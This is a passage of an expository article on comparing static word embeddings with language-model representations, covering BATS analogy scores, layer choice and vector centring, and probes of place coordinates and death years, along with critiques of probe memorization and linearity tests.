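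For this reason, *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* uses layer 20 of Llama's 32. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layer was not the best for any combination of model and word property. In their five causal models, which have 14 to 32 billion parameters, less than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model.

Vulić and colleagues tested the layers of BERT-base on BATS, using 3CosAdd and hidden states averaged over up to 100 sentences.

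| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 22.0 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 22.9 |

The partial recovery in the last layers may occur because BERT is trained to predict the word at the current position. Causal models are trained to predict the next word, so their training gives no similar reason to expect a recovery. Many studies use the last layer anyway. Feng and colleagues, for example, chose it partly because it comes after all the others and should in theory contain the most context.

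### Thirteen models on BATS

Mahajan and colleagues fed about 80,000 words from WordNet to each language model, one at a time and without context, and took the last layer's hidden state, averaged over the tokens if a word had several. The table gives the percentage of BATS questions each model answered correctly under the five scoring rules. The sentence encoders have under a billion parameters and were trained to turn whole sentences into vectors.

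| Model | Kind | Offset similarity | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 (OpenAI) | commercial embedding model | 23.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 44.7 | 37.5 |
| PaLM Gecko (Google) | commercial embedding model | 19.3 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| GloVe | static | 15.2 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| word2vec | static | 12.0 | 32.3 | 31.0 | 38.6 | 46.1 |
| SBERT | sentence encoder | 8.6 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 48.7 |
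| LASER | sentence encoder | 12.1 | 22.7 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| USE | sentence encoder | 2.5 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 45.0 |
| SimCSE | sentence encoder | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 | open language model | 5.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| OLMo | open language model | 0.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 | open language model | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral | open language model | 0.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
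| OpenELM | open language model | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, large language models "perform better on analogy tasks" for words in isolation. That claim depends on the two commercial embedding models. All five open language models score below both static embeddings under every scoring rule. With 3CosAdd, the seven models that the paper classes as large average 16%, compared with 22% for the six it calls classical. The body of the paper makes the more careful claim that GloVe and word2vec often rank above the open models. Even the commercial ada-002 scores below GloVe under LRCos.

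The claim first appeared, with more support, in an earlier version of the study, *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Santu, 2024). That version covered ada-002, PaLM, Llama 2 and three sentence encoders, but not word2vec or GloVe. Under 3CosAdd, the large models averaged 32%, compared with 21% for the encoders. The four open models added later all scored about 5% or less.

For Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, the example pair did not help at all. Mahajan and colleagues also report a nearest-neighbour baseline like Linzen's. Averaged over the four families of relations, it scored 6 to 7% for these three models, slightly higher than 3CosAdd. For GloVe, the baseline scored 16%, less than half of what 3CosAdd scored.

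The type of relation also matters. Each cell below gives the percentage correct with 3CosAdd and then with LRCos.

| Model | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 76 / 61 | 68 / 48 | 12 / 28 | 10 / 13 |
| PaLM Gecko | 74 / 78 | 61 / 71 | 12 / 40 | 12 / 24 |
| GloVe | 72 / 88 | 35 / 54 | 26 / 44 | 6 / 9 |
| word2vec | 78 / 93 | 32 / 60 | 14 / 22 | 6 / 9 |
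| Llama 2 | 23 / 15 | 27 / 15 | 6 / 18 | 2 / 5 |

GloVe beats both commercial models on encyclopedic relations under either rule. With 3CosAdd, the commercial models' overall lead comes from derivational relations, such as *life* and *lifeless*. Without these, ada-002 would average 32% and GloVe 35%. Derived words often share a token with their root, which gives a model built on word pieces information that GloVe lacks. The experiment didn't include FastText, which also builds words from pieces and would have been a useful control. PaLM's lead on lexical relations is harder to explain by spelling, since words such as *car* and *engine* have no pieces in common.

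### Fewer words to choose from

The static embeddings also had an easier search because they had fewer candidates. Of the 80,000 words, word2vec covers only about 50,000 and GloVe about 60,000, and Mahajan and colleagues evaluated each on the words in its vocabulary. Removing wrong candidates can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. The missing words are presumably rare, and some may be the kind that mislead a language model, such as *lifelessness*, which shares most of its pieces with *lifeless*.

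On questions that every model can answer, a common word list could therefore only raise the language models' published scores. Ada-002's 6-point lead over GloVe might grow and Llama 3's deficit might shrink, though the extra candidates seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The static embeddings may also have been tested on fewer questions about rare words because their vocabularies were smaller, and the published averages don't separate this effect from that of the extra candidates. Vulić and colleagues had avoided this problem five years earlier by using one word list for BERT and fastText.

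### Vectors in a narrow cone

A cosine of 0.9 could indicate near-synonyms in one model and a random pair of words in another. Ethayarajh found that hidden states lie in a narrow cone in every layer of the models he tested, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. Mahajan and colleagues compared billions of random word pairs and found higher cosines in OpenELM, ada-002 and the Llama models than in PaLM or any of the older models.

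This makes cosines hard to compare between models, and it can change which word scores highest. In an invented example, every vector has 10 as its first number. The analogy rule has produced the target (10, 1, 1), and there are two candidates.

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with the target | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, far from the centre | (10, 3, 3) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
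| Wrong direction, near the centre | (10, 1, −1) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The wrong candidate scores highest because the shared first number dominates the cosine. Centring removes this shared number by subtracting the average vector μ of the whole vocabulary from each vector, v′(w) = v(w) − μ. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) centre the vectors separately for each layer, since each has its own average, before comparing eight language models with fastText. Earlier studies often omitted such steps. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) observed that most work used contextual vectors unprocessed.

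Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance:

z(w) = C^(−1/2) · (v(w) − μ),

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. Without it, a few directions with very large variation can drown out the rest, whatever they encode. The drawback is that whitening also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

Mahajan and colleagues report neither step, but their results suggest that centring alone would not fix the open models' low scores. Offset similarity uses only differences between vectors, and centring doesn't change these because it subtracts the same vector from every word. Llama 3 scored 0.2% under that rule, while ada-002, whose vectors are also crowded, scored highest. If geometry is the problem for Llama 3, the likelier cause is a few dominant directions, and whitening would test this.

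### Averaging over sentences and choosing a layer

Two studies from 2020 had already shown how much the extraction method matters. Bommasani and colleagues compared word vectors with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. The table shows rank correlations on four sets of ratings.

| Vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
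| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BERT-large, layer 6, averaged | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 (24 layers), best layer, averaged | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

BERT's averages come from 500,000 sentences, or about 250 for each of the 2,005 words, and are much worse with fewer. The smaller BERT scored 0.52 on RG65 with 10,000 sentences, below both static embeddings, and 0.73 with 500,000. With more sentences, the best layer was also a later one, probably because later layers vary more with context and need more averaging. GPT-2 did no better than word2vec on three of the four sets, even with the best layer chosen for each set, and that layer was always among the first few.

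Vulić and colleagues tested word vectors on relations, which similarity ratings don't measure. On BATS, their best BERT vectors beat fastText's. Those BERT vectors were averaged over many sentences and several layers, and no single layer matched them. Using sentences helped less when a classifier sorted word pairs into lexical relations. In English, vectors from words encoded on their own scored within half a point of the best averaged vectors.

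The contrast with the open models in the 2025 experiment suggests that the extraction method may explain some of the gap. We can't yet say how much, because nobody has repeated that experiment using Llama 3's middle layers and averaging over sentences. The models also differ in other ways, since BERT is a masked model and Llama a causal one.

### Comparing the whole geometry

One can also compare two sets of vectors without asking any questions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into templates such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving ..." and read the hidden states at each word. For every model they then made a table of the similarities between all the words and measured how well two such tables agree:

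CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩).

K and L are the two centred tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Hu and colleagues use a version corrected for small samples. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the words identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, because the formula uses only the tables.

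For most pairs of language models, agreement stayed above 0.7 at matching depths, with a modest drop near the last layers. Hu and colleagues also compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe. As a control, they pooled the words from all the templates and placed them at random in the positions around each test word, which kept the same words in the input but made the sentences meaningless. Agreement was clearly lower in all these comparisons. A randomly drawn pair of language models given real sentences agreed more closely than a randomly drawn control pair at least 91% of the time. The advantage of real sentences over scrambled text grew in the deeper layers.

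Hu and colleagues conclude that language models share more than co-occurrence statistics. Their scrambled-text control shows that the shared arrangement depends on meaningful context, but scrambled text is unlike anything in the training data, and models may simply differ in how they process it. The comparison with static vectors has a similar weakness, because the language models all process the same templates, which word2vec and GloVe can't do, and some are closely related, such as three Ministral models derived from one larger model. Hu and colleagues also don't report how well word2vec agrees with GloVe, so we don't know how much agreement to expect between two models that both rely on co-occurrence.

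Language-model vectors matched static vectors most closely for words with many near neighbours in word2vec, but agreement under scrambled context didn't depend on the number of neighbours. These figures don't measure relational knowledge directly, because two embeddings could each have a consistent offset from countries to capitals and still arrange the countries differently.

### What a low score can show

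If analogy rules fail on vectors from a language model, the result applies only to the combination of input, layer and scoring rule tested. The relation may still be present in another layer, or in the same vectors in a form that addition and cosine don't reveal.

Vulić and colleagues give an example of the second case. They averaged BERT's upper layers for bare words, much like the vectors in the 2025 experiment. The cosines between these vectors correlated at only 0.22 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.56 for vectors from the lower layers. Yet a classifier given the same upper-layer vectors identified the lexical relation of 70% of English word pairs, more than it did with fastText vectors. Cosine alone would have greatly underestimated how useful these vectors were.

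Other methods recover BATS relations without treating the model as a table of word vectors. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* wrote prompts for the BATS relations and found that linear maps from GPT-J's early and middle layers reproduce many of the morphological ones. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gave models a few example pairs as text and had them fill in the missing word. Neither BERT model beat the GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues had trained, but ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT, beat them by a large margin, most of all on derivation and lexical relations. A 2026 study, *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, took vectors for whole relations from GPT-J's activations and used them to steer its answers to BATS questions. The vectors improved its accuracy only slightly, by 3% for inflection, so extracting a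 relation instead of a word doesn't guarantee a large gain either.

A low score for a language model's word vectors can be misleading about how much the model has learned. 3CosAdd on Llama 3's word vectors got 1% of the encyclopedic questions in BATS right. Llama 3.1, a close successor of the same size, ranked the correct answer first for 62% of the facts in BEAR. The two tests differ in difficulty and format, but a model family that had not learned such facts could not have scored 62%.

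## Reading places and dates from vectors

A trained probe can find information that addition and cosine miss, but its score can overstate what the language model contributes. The probe may have learned the answer from its own training labels, or much simpler vectors may contain the same information. In the best-known case, from 2023, probes on Llama 2 predicted where places are and when people died so accurately that researchers saw the beginnings of a world model in it. Probes on static vectors can predict much of the same information.

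### Relations with numbers for objects

Latitude links a place to a number, as in (Paris, latitude, 48.86), and year of death links a person to a number, as in (Dante, year-of-death, 1321). These relations have no set of candidate answers to choose from, and an answer can be nearly right.

The usual probe for them is ridge regression. Let A be a table with one row for each place, containing its vector, and let Y contain the coordinates. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

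‖Y − A·W‖² + λ · ‖W‖²,

and the exact solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit quirks of the training places. Researchers choose λ by leaving out training items and predicting them from the rest. The predicted latitude of a new place is a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, plus a constant.

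The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (true value − prediction)² / Σ (true value − mean)².

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. Suppose three places lie at latitudes 10, 40 and 70, and a probe predicts 20, 40 and 60. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the mean to 1,800, so R² is 0.89, yet two of the three predictions are about 1,100 km off. When the targets are spread over the whole world, R² can be high even if the errors are large.

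### From word2vec to Llama 2

An early comparison found no clear advantage for language models. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. For the language models, they averaged the hidden states of the last four layers. The table gives the mean error in kilometres on cities outside the training set.

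| Vectors | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Any model, shuffled coordinates | about 6,900 | about 8,000 |

BERT-large did best with the linear probe and word2vec did best with the neural network, so the best model depended on the probe. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models were not significantly better than word2vec. They also noticed that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

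Larger models soon did much better. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) tested whether language models could write out a city's coordinates. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave an answer for 89% of cities, and those answers were off by 864 km on average. OPT, at the same size, answered for only 18% of cities, with an average error of 2,452 km.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) attributed the earlier result to the models' small size. They probed Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six large sets of names. The world places include cities, lakes and buildings whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures are up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and applied ridge regression to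 the hidden state at its last token. The table shows R² on held-out names.

| Set | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

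Neural-network probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that the information is available in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

They also pointed out a weakness in this evidence. If the hidden states contain a separate feature for each country, a probe can use each country's latitude as the weight of its feature, which puts every place at the centre of its country. In that case the model represents only which country a place belongs to, and the probe has learned the map from its training labels.

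Gurnee and Tegmark tested their location probe by leaving one country at a time out of its training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence for real spatial features. They did not test static vectors on their data.

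### The same names with static vectors

Barenholtz made the missing comparison for the world places and the historical figures, using the same split into training and test names and the same kind of probe. A name's static vector is the average of its words' vectors. Each model's score covers only the test names with at least one word in that model's vocabulary.

| Vectors | Places covered | Coordinates, R² | Figures covered | Year of death, R² |
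|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 85% | 0.50 | 98% | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 88% | 0.56 | 97% | 0.42 |
| fastText | 92% | 0.59 | 98% | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.78 |

The Llama scores come from Barenholtz's own run, which closely reproduced the published ones. Llama scores far higher, but the averaged word vectors reach between half and three-quarters of its R² without any processing of the name.

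Llama's hidden states are much longer than the static vectors, so its probe has many more weights. Barenholtz therefore reduced the hidden states to 300 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. On the names that GloVe covers, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death, so the extra dimensions explain very little of Llama's lead.

Llama's lead over the static embeddings comes from the layers after its initial token vectors (layer 0). Averaging the layer-0 vectors over all the tokens of a name gave 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the static embeddings.

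### Vectors for known entities

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, whereas a language model may have learned which one a longer name refers to. To measure how much this matters, Barenholtz used static entity vectors from *Wikipedia2Vec* (2018), which learns vectors for words and Wikipedia articles together. It adds two tasks to ordinary skip-gram, predicting the words around each link to an article and predicting which articles are linked to one another.

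Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table compares all the vectors on only these names, which are easier for every model.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error, km | Year of death, R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
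| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Giving each entity its own vector improves the scores considerably. Wikipedia2Vec learns word vectors and entity vectors from the same text in the same training, but the entity vectors score 13 to 18 points higher. On year of death, they beat Pythia and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama. On coordinates, they match Pythia and trail Llama by 0.11.

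The static entity vectors and Pythia have nearly the same R² on coordinates, but the median error is twice as large for the entity vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it a lot. Pythia evidently puts most places fairly close to their true location and some very far away, while the entity vectors' errors are more even in size.

Barenholtz warns that this comparison is uneven. Each entity vector is already tied to one place or person, while Llama has to work out the identity from the name. The entity vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is where the names come from. Llama has the advantages of being vastly larger and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Barenholtz calls the entity result an existence proof that, once the entity is identified, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance.

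### Country and century account for most of the score

A probe could reach these scores with very coarse knowledge. Barenholtz calculated the score of a baseline that was given each test place's country and predicted the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The equivalent baseline for year of death, which used the century instead of the country, scored 1.00 to two decimals, because a century is short compared with a range of almost 2,800 years. Even Llama scores below these baselines, and a model that encoded more than the right country or century could score barely any higher than they do.

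To look for knowledge of differences within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A model that encodes only group membership scores 0 on this measure.

| Vectors | Latitude within continents | Latitude / longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
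| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country baseline | 0.92 | | |

Llama's vectors order the places on a continent from south to north quite well, but knowing only each place's country would give an even better ordering. Llama's ordering is weak within countries, and none of the models order people usefully by date within a century. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from identifying the right country or century, which richer word associations could also explain.

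A further test by Barenholtz suggests that the table understates what Llama holds. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² dropped to 0.01 or less, as expected, but it ordered places within countries much better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe presumably used its weights to tell countries apart, because errors between countries dominate the squared error it minimises. Also removing the information shared with static vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama therefore holds a fair amount of finer geographic information that a linear map from static vectors doesn't supply.

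Holding out whole groups is a harder test. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, the probe had to extend a linear rule to a part of the world absent from its training data, which is difficult even for a model that represents geography well. All the vectors did worse than always guessing the average of the held-out places. R² was between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word vectors and the transformers. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Predicted longitudes in the Americas were typically more than 140 degrees off.

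Dates are a fairer test, since a missing period can lie between two known ones. Leaving out each of five periods in turn gave an R² of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for word2vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama's median error was 97 years and GloVe's was 183. The entity vectors had matched Llama on year of death when no period was left out. Their failure here, though on fewer people, suggests that they and Llama store dates differently.

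### How text carries geography

The probe must be relying on words associated with certain parts of the world, because no word vector contains a coordinate. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names rises or falls with longitude. The vectors for British spellings such as *organising* and *centred* are closer to those of eastern places, and the vectors for names of American universities are closer to those of western ones. Words such as *mozambican* and *dengue* are associated with southern latitudes.

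Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such associations can add up to something that looks like a map. They assume that how often two places or two years occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. The main directions of the word vectors then turn out to be waves. For a repeating series such as the months, with positions x, the vector of each word is proportional to

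[a₁ cos(k₁x), a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₂ sin(k₂x), …],

where the k are the frequencies of the waves and the a are their sizes. Slow waves are the largest, so they survive even in short vectors. A linear probe can add such waves together until they approximate a straight line, which gives the position itself. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe uses and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map.

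They found the predicted patterns in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a language model's hidden states. The circle of months remained even after they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words such as *ski* and *beach* also indicate the season. Korchinski and colleagues had explained the same robustness for analogies. Given this theory, we can't presume that a timeline or map in the vectors requires more than co-occurrence, though language models may still use more.

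Some of the information is in the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. This reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, as high as any of the averaged word vectors, though Garg also allowed nonlinear probes. Spelling often reveals a name's language, and about a quarter of the original world names also ended in a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these into forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which a probe can place in the United States from the word "Iowa" alone.

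Garg therefore reports what share of the remaining room a probe recovers,

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with the spelling score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. By this measure, the published Llama probes recover 63–77% for world and US places. For New York City, the floor is 0.33, and the Llama scores of 0.22 to 0.36 are no better than spelling. Applying the same formula with entity vectors as the floor, Llama-2-7B recovers about half of the remaining room on coordinates and a tenth on year of death.

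### Map or associations?

Barenholtz leaves open whether Llama has a world model. Llama may have learned richer associations than GloVe did because it trained on more text and recognizes names better. The success of the entity vectors and the dominance of countries and centuries fit this explanation. Alternatively, Llama's layers may build a representation of space and time that the probe recovers imperfectly. Llama's smaller typical errors, its ordering of places within countries and its better predictions for missing periods fit this second explanation, but an advanced form of association could also produce them.

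Gurnee and Tegmark have one kind of evidence that static vectors can't provide. They found single neurons in Llama 2 whose activity varies with location or date. When they fixed one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. This shows that the model uses at least some information about time, though not necessarily everything a probe with 4,096 weights can extract.

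The results show fairly clearly that Llama holds more precise information about places than any of the static vectors tested, but that for year of death, most of its advantage over averaged word vectors disappears once the static vectors represent the right person. Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B, so the gap may be wider for current models.

### What a probe can learn by itself

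Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity rather than from the vectors. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

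| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network is as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between vectors. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 compared with 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

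Place names need a different control from the words in a part-of-speech test. Most of those words also occur in the training text, so a probe can score well by memorizing them, but each place name occurs only once. Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates and found that probes can't predict random locations for new cities. Countries do recur, however, so a probe can memorize where each one is. A control task modeled on Hewitt and Liang's would move each country, with all its places, to a random position and retrain the probe. The places in the test set belong to 273 countries and territories, and Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a probe that can recognize the country has more than enough weights to learn any such scrambled map. If the score stayed high, it would reflect country membership and not geography.

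Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives *love* the same label everywhere, although real text uses it as both noun and verb. The best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the vectors, which penalizes a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as a standard check.

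Another method needs no trained probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) apply a vector offset to whole texts. They subtract the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, then rank all other texts by their cosine with the result. They report that this put US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. The method has so little to fit that it can't memorize much, but the speeches are full of names and events that date them. The study also doesn't compare its commercial embedding models with static vectors.

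### A perfect score from arbitrary vectors

Memorization is hardest to rule out when researchers score a probe on the same pairs that they used to fit it. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, asked how linearly GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT encode the relations in BATS, to which they added about 50 pairs per relation. They joined the two word vectors of each pair end to end and looked for a matrix M that maps every true pair to zero and every false pair to a vector of length 1 or more. The error is the average squared length of the results for the true pairs:

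error = (1/p) · Σ ‖M · (a, b)‖²,

where p is the number of true pairs (a, b).

| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that all three models encode morphology linearly and that the two language models generally encode relations more linearly than GloVe. They don't consider the following argument, which casts doubt on the zeros.

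A joined GloVe pair has 600 numbers. The derivational relations have between 101 and 202 true pairs each, so the true pairs of one relation span at most 202 of the 600 dimensions. That leaves at least 398 directions at right angles to every true pair. A matrix made from these directions maps every true pair to exactly zero, whatever the vectors mean. The false pairs must also land far enough from zero, and multiplying the matrix by a large enough number ensures this for any false pair outside the space that the true pairs span. All false pairs lie outside that space if the relation is one-to-one and the vectors are random and in general position, meaning that they have no accidental dependence on one another.

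An example with arbitrary two-number vectors shows this. *Walk* is (1, 0), *walked* is (2, 1), *sing* is (0, 1) and *sang* is (1, 3). A single row of weights, (−2, −1, 1, 0), is enough.

| Pair | Joined vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| walk, walked (true) | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 0 |
| sing, sang (true) | (0, 1, 1, 3) | 0 |
| walk, sang (false) | (1, 0, 1, 3) | −1 |
| sing, walked (false) | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1 |

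The error is zero, although the vectors contain no information about verbs. The weights would be useless for a new pair such as *run* and *ran*. Karkada and colleagues observed a similar effect in regression. When they gave a probe as many components as there were training years, its training error fell to zero, but its error on years outside the training set rose sharply.

We would therefore expect zeros for morphology from random vectors too, so the zeros can't show that GloVe, RoBERTa or ModernBERT encodes these relations. The models may well encode them. For instance, LRCos gets most of the inflection questions in BATS right using GloVe vectors. Testing M on true pairs left out of the fitting would settle whether the models encode these relations, because random vectors would fail that test.

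### Relations whose shape forces an error

The errors for the other relations are also hard to interpret, for a reason that the paper again doesn't discuss. For any words whatsoever, the joined vectors satisfy

(a₂, b₂) = (a₂, b₁) + (a₁, b₂) − (a₁, b₁).

For example, in the relation between countries and their languages, India has both Hindi and English, and the United Kingdom has English but not Hindi. If a₁ is India, a₂ is the United Kingdom, b₁ is English and b₂ is Hindi, the three pairs on the right are true and the pair on the left is false. If M mapped the three true pairs to zero, it would have to map the false one to zero as well. But the method requires the false pair to have a length of at least 1, so the squared lengths for the three true pairs must add up to at least 1/3 in any embedding, however well it represents countries and languages.

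The problem arises whenever some subjects share one object but not another, which is typical of many-to-many relations and never happens in one-to-one relations. Accordingly, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues find errors above 1 in all three models for part-whole relations, where many things share parts, and errors of about 0.33 for opposites, which share few words. They also find that India fits better with Hindi than with English, and attribute this to English being less exclusively associated with India. The identity offers a simpler explanation, because many countries share English but have different second languages, so more of these forced errors involve English.

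RoBERTa and ModernBERT may have lower errors than GloVe on lexical relations because their vectors are longer. The shape of a relation can't explain the difference, since it is the same for every model. Joining the two vectors in a pair gives 600 numbers for GloVe and at least 1,536 for either language model. Lexical relations have 965 true pairs on average, which is more than the first figure but fewer than the second. Fitting random vectors of each length to the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

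## How to design a fair comparison

Whether a comparison is fair depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for a product wants the one that gives the most correct answers, while someone studying neural networks may want to know what the extra layers contribute. Studies comparing static embeddings with language models have addressed three questions, and each needs its own controls.

| Question | Hold equal | Leave unequal |
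|---|---|---|
| Which model is more useful? | the questions and the marking | training text, size, vocabulary, ability to answer without a list |
| Which kind of model stores more from the same text? | text, word coverage, answer options, relation information, supervision, storage | the way the model learns |
| Does a finding require context-dependent computation? | test items, probe, number of dimensions | training text, even knowledge of which entity a name refers to |

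Equalizing the models would defeat the purpose of the first question, because a language model's larger corpus and ability to answer freely are part of what a user gets. The question about storage needs the most controls, and published studies are furthest from answering it.

If static vectors reproduce a finding, the finding doesn't require context-dependent computation, even if the vectors were trained on more text or came with each entity already identified. Their failure would be only weak evidence that it does, because better static vectors might succeed. Barenholtz therefore treats the static scores as a lower bound on what word associations can support, and also warns that the paper's comparison can't separate the effects of corpus size, training objective, architecture, context and dimension.

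### Training text

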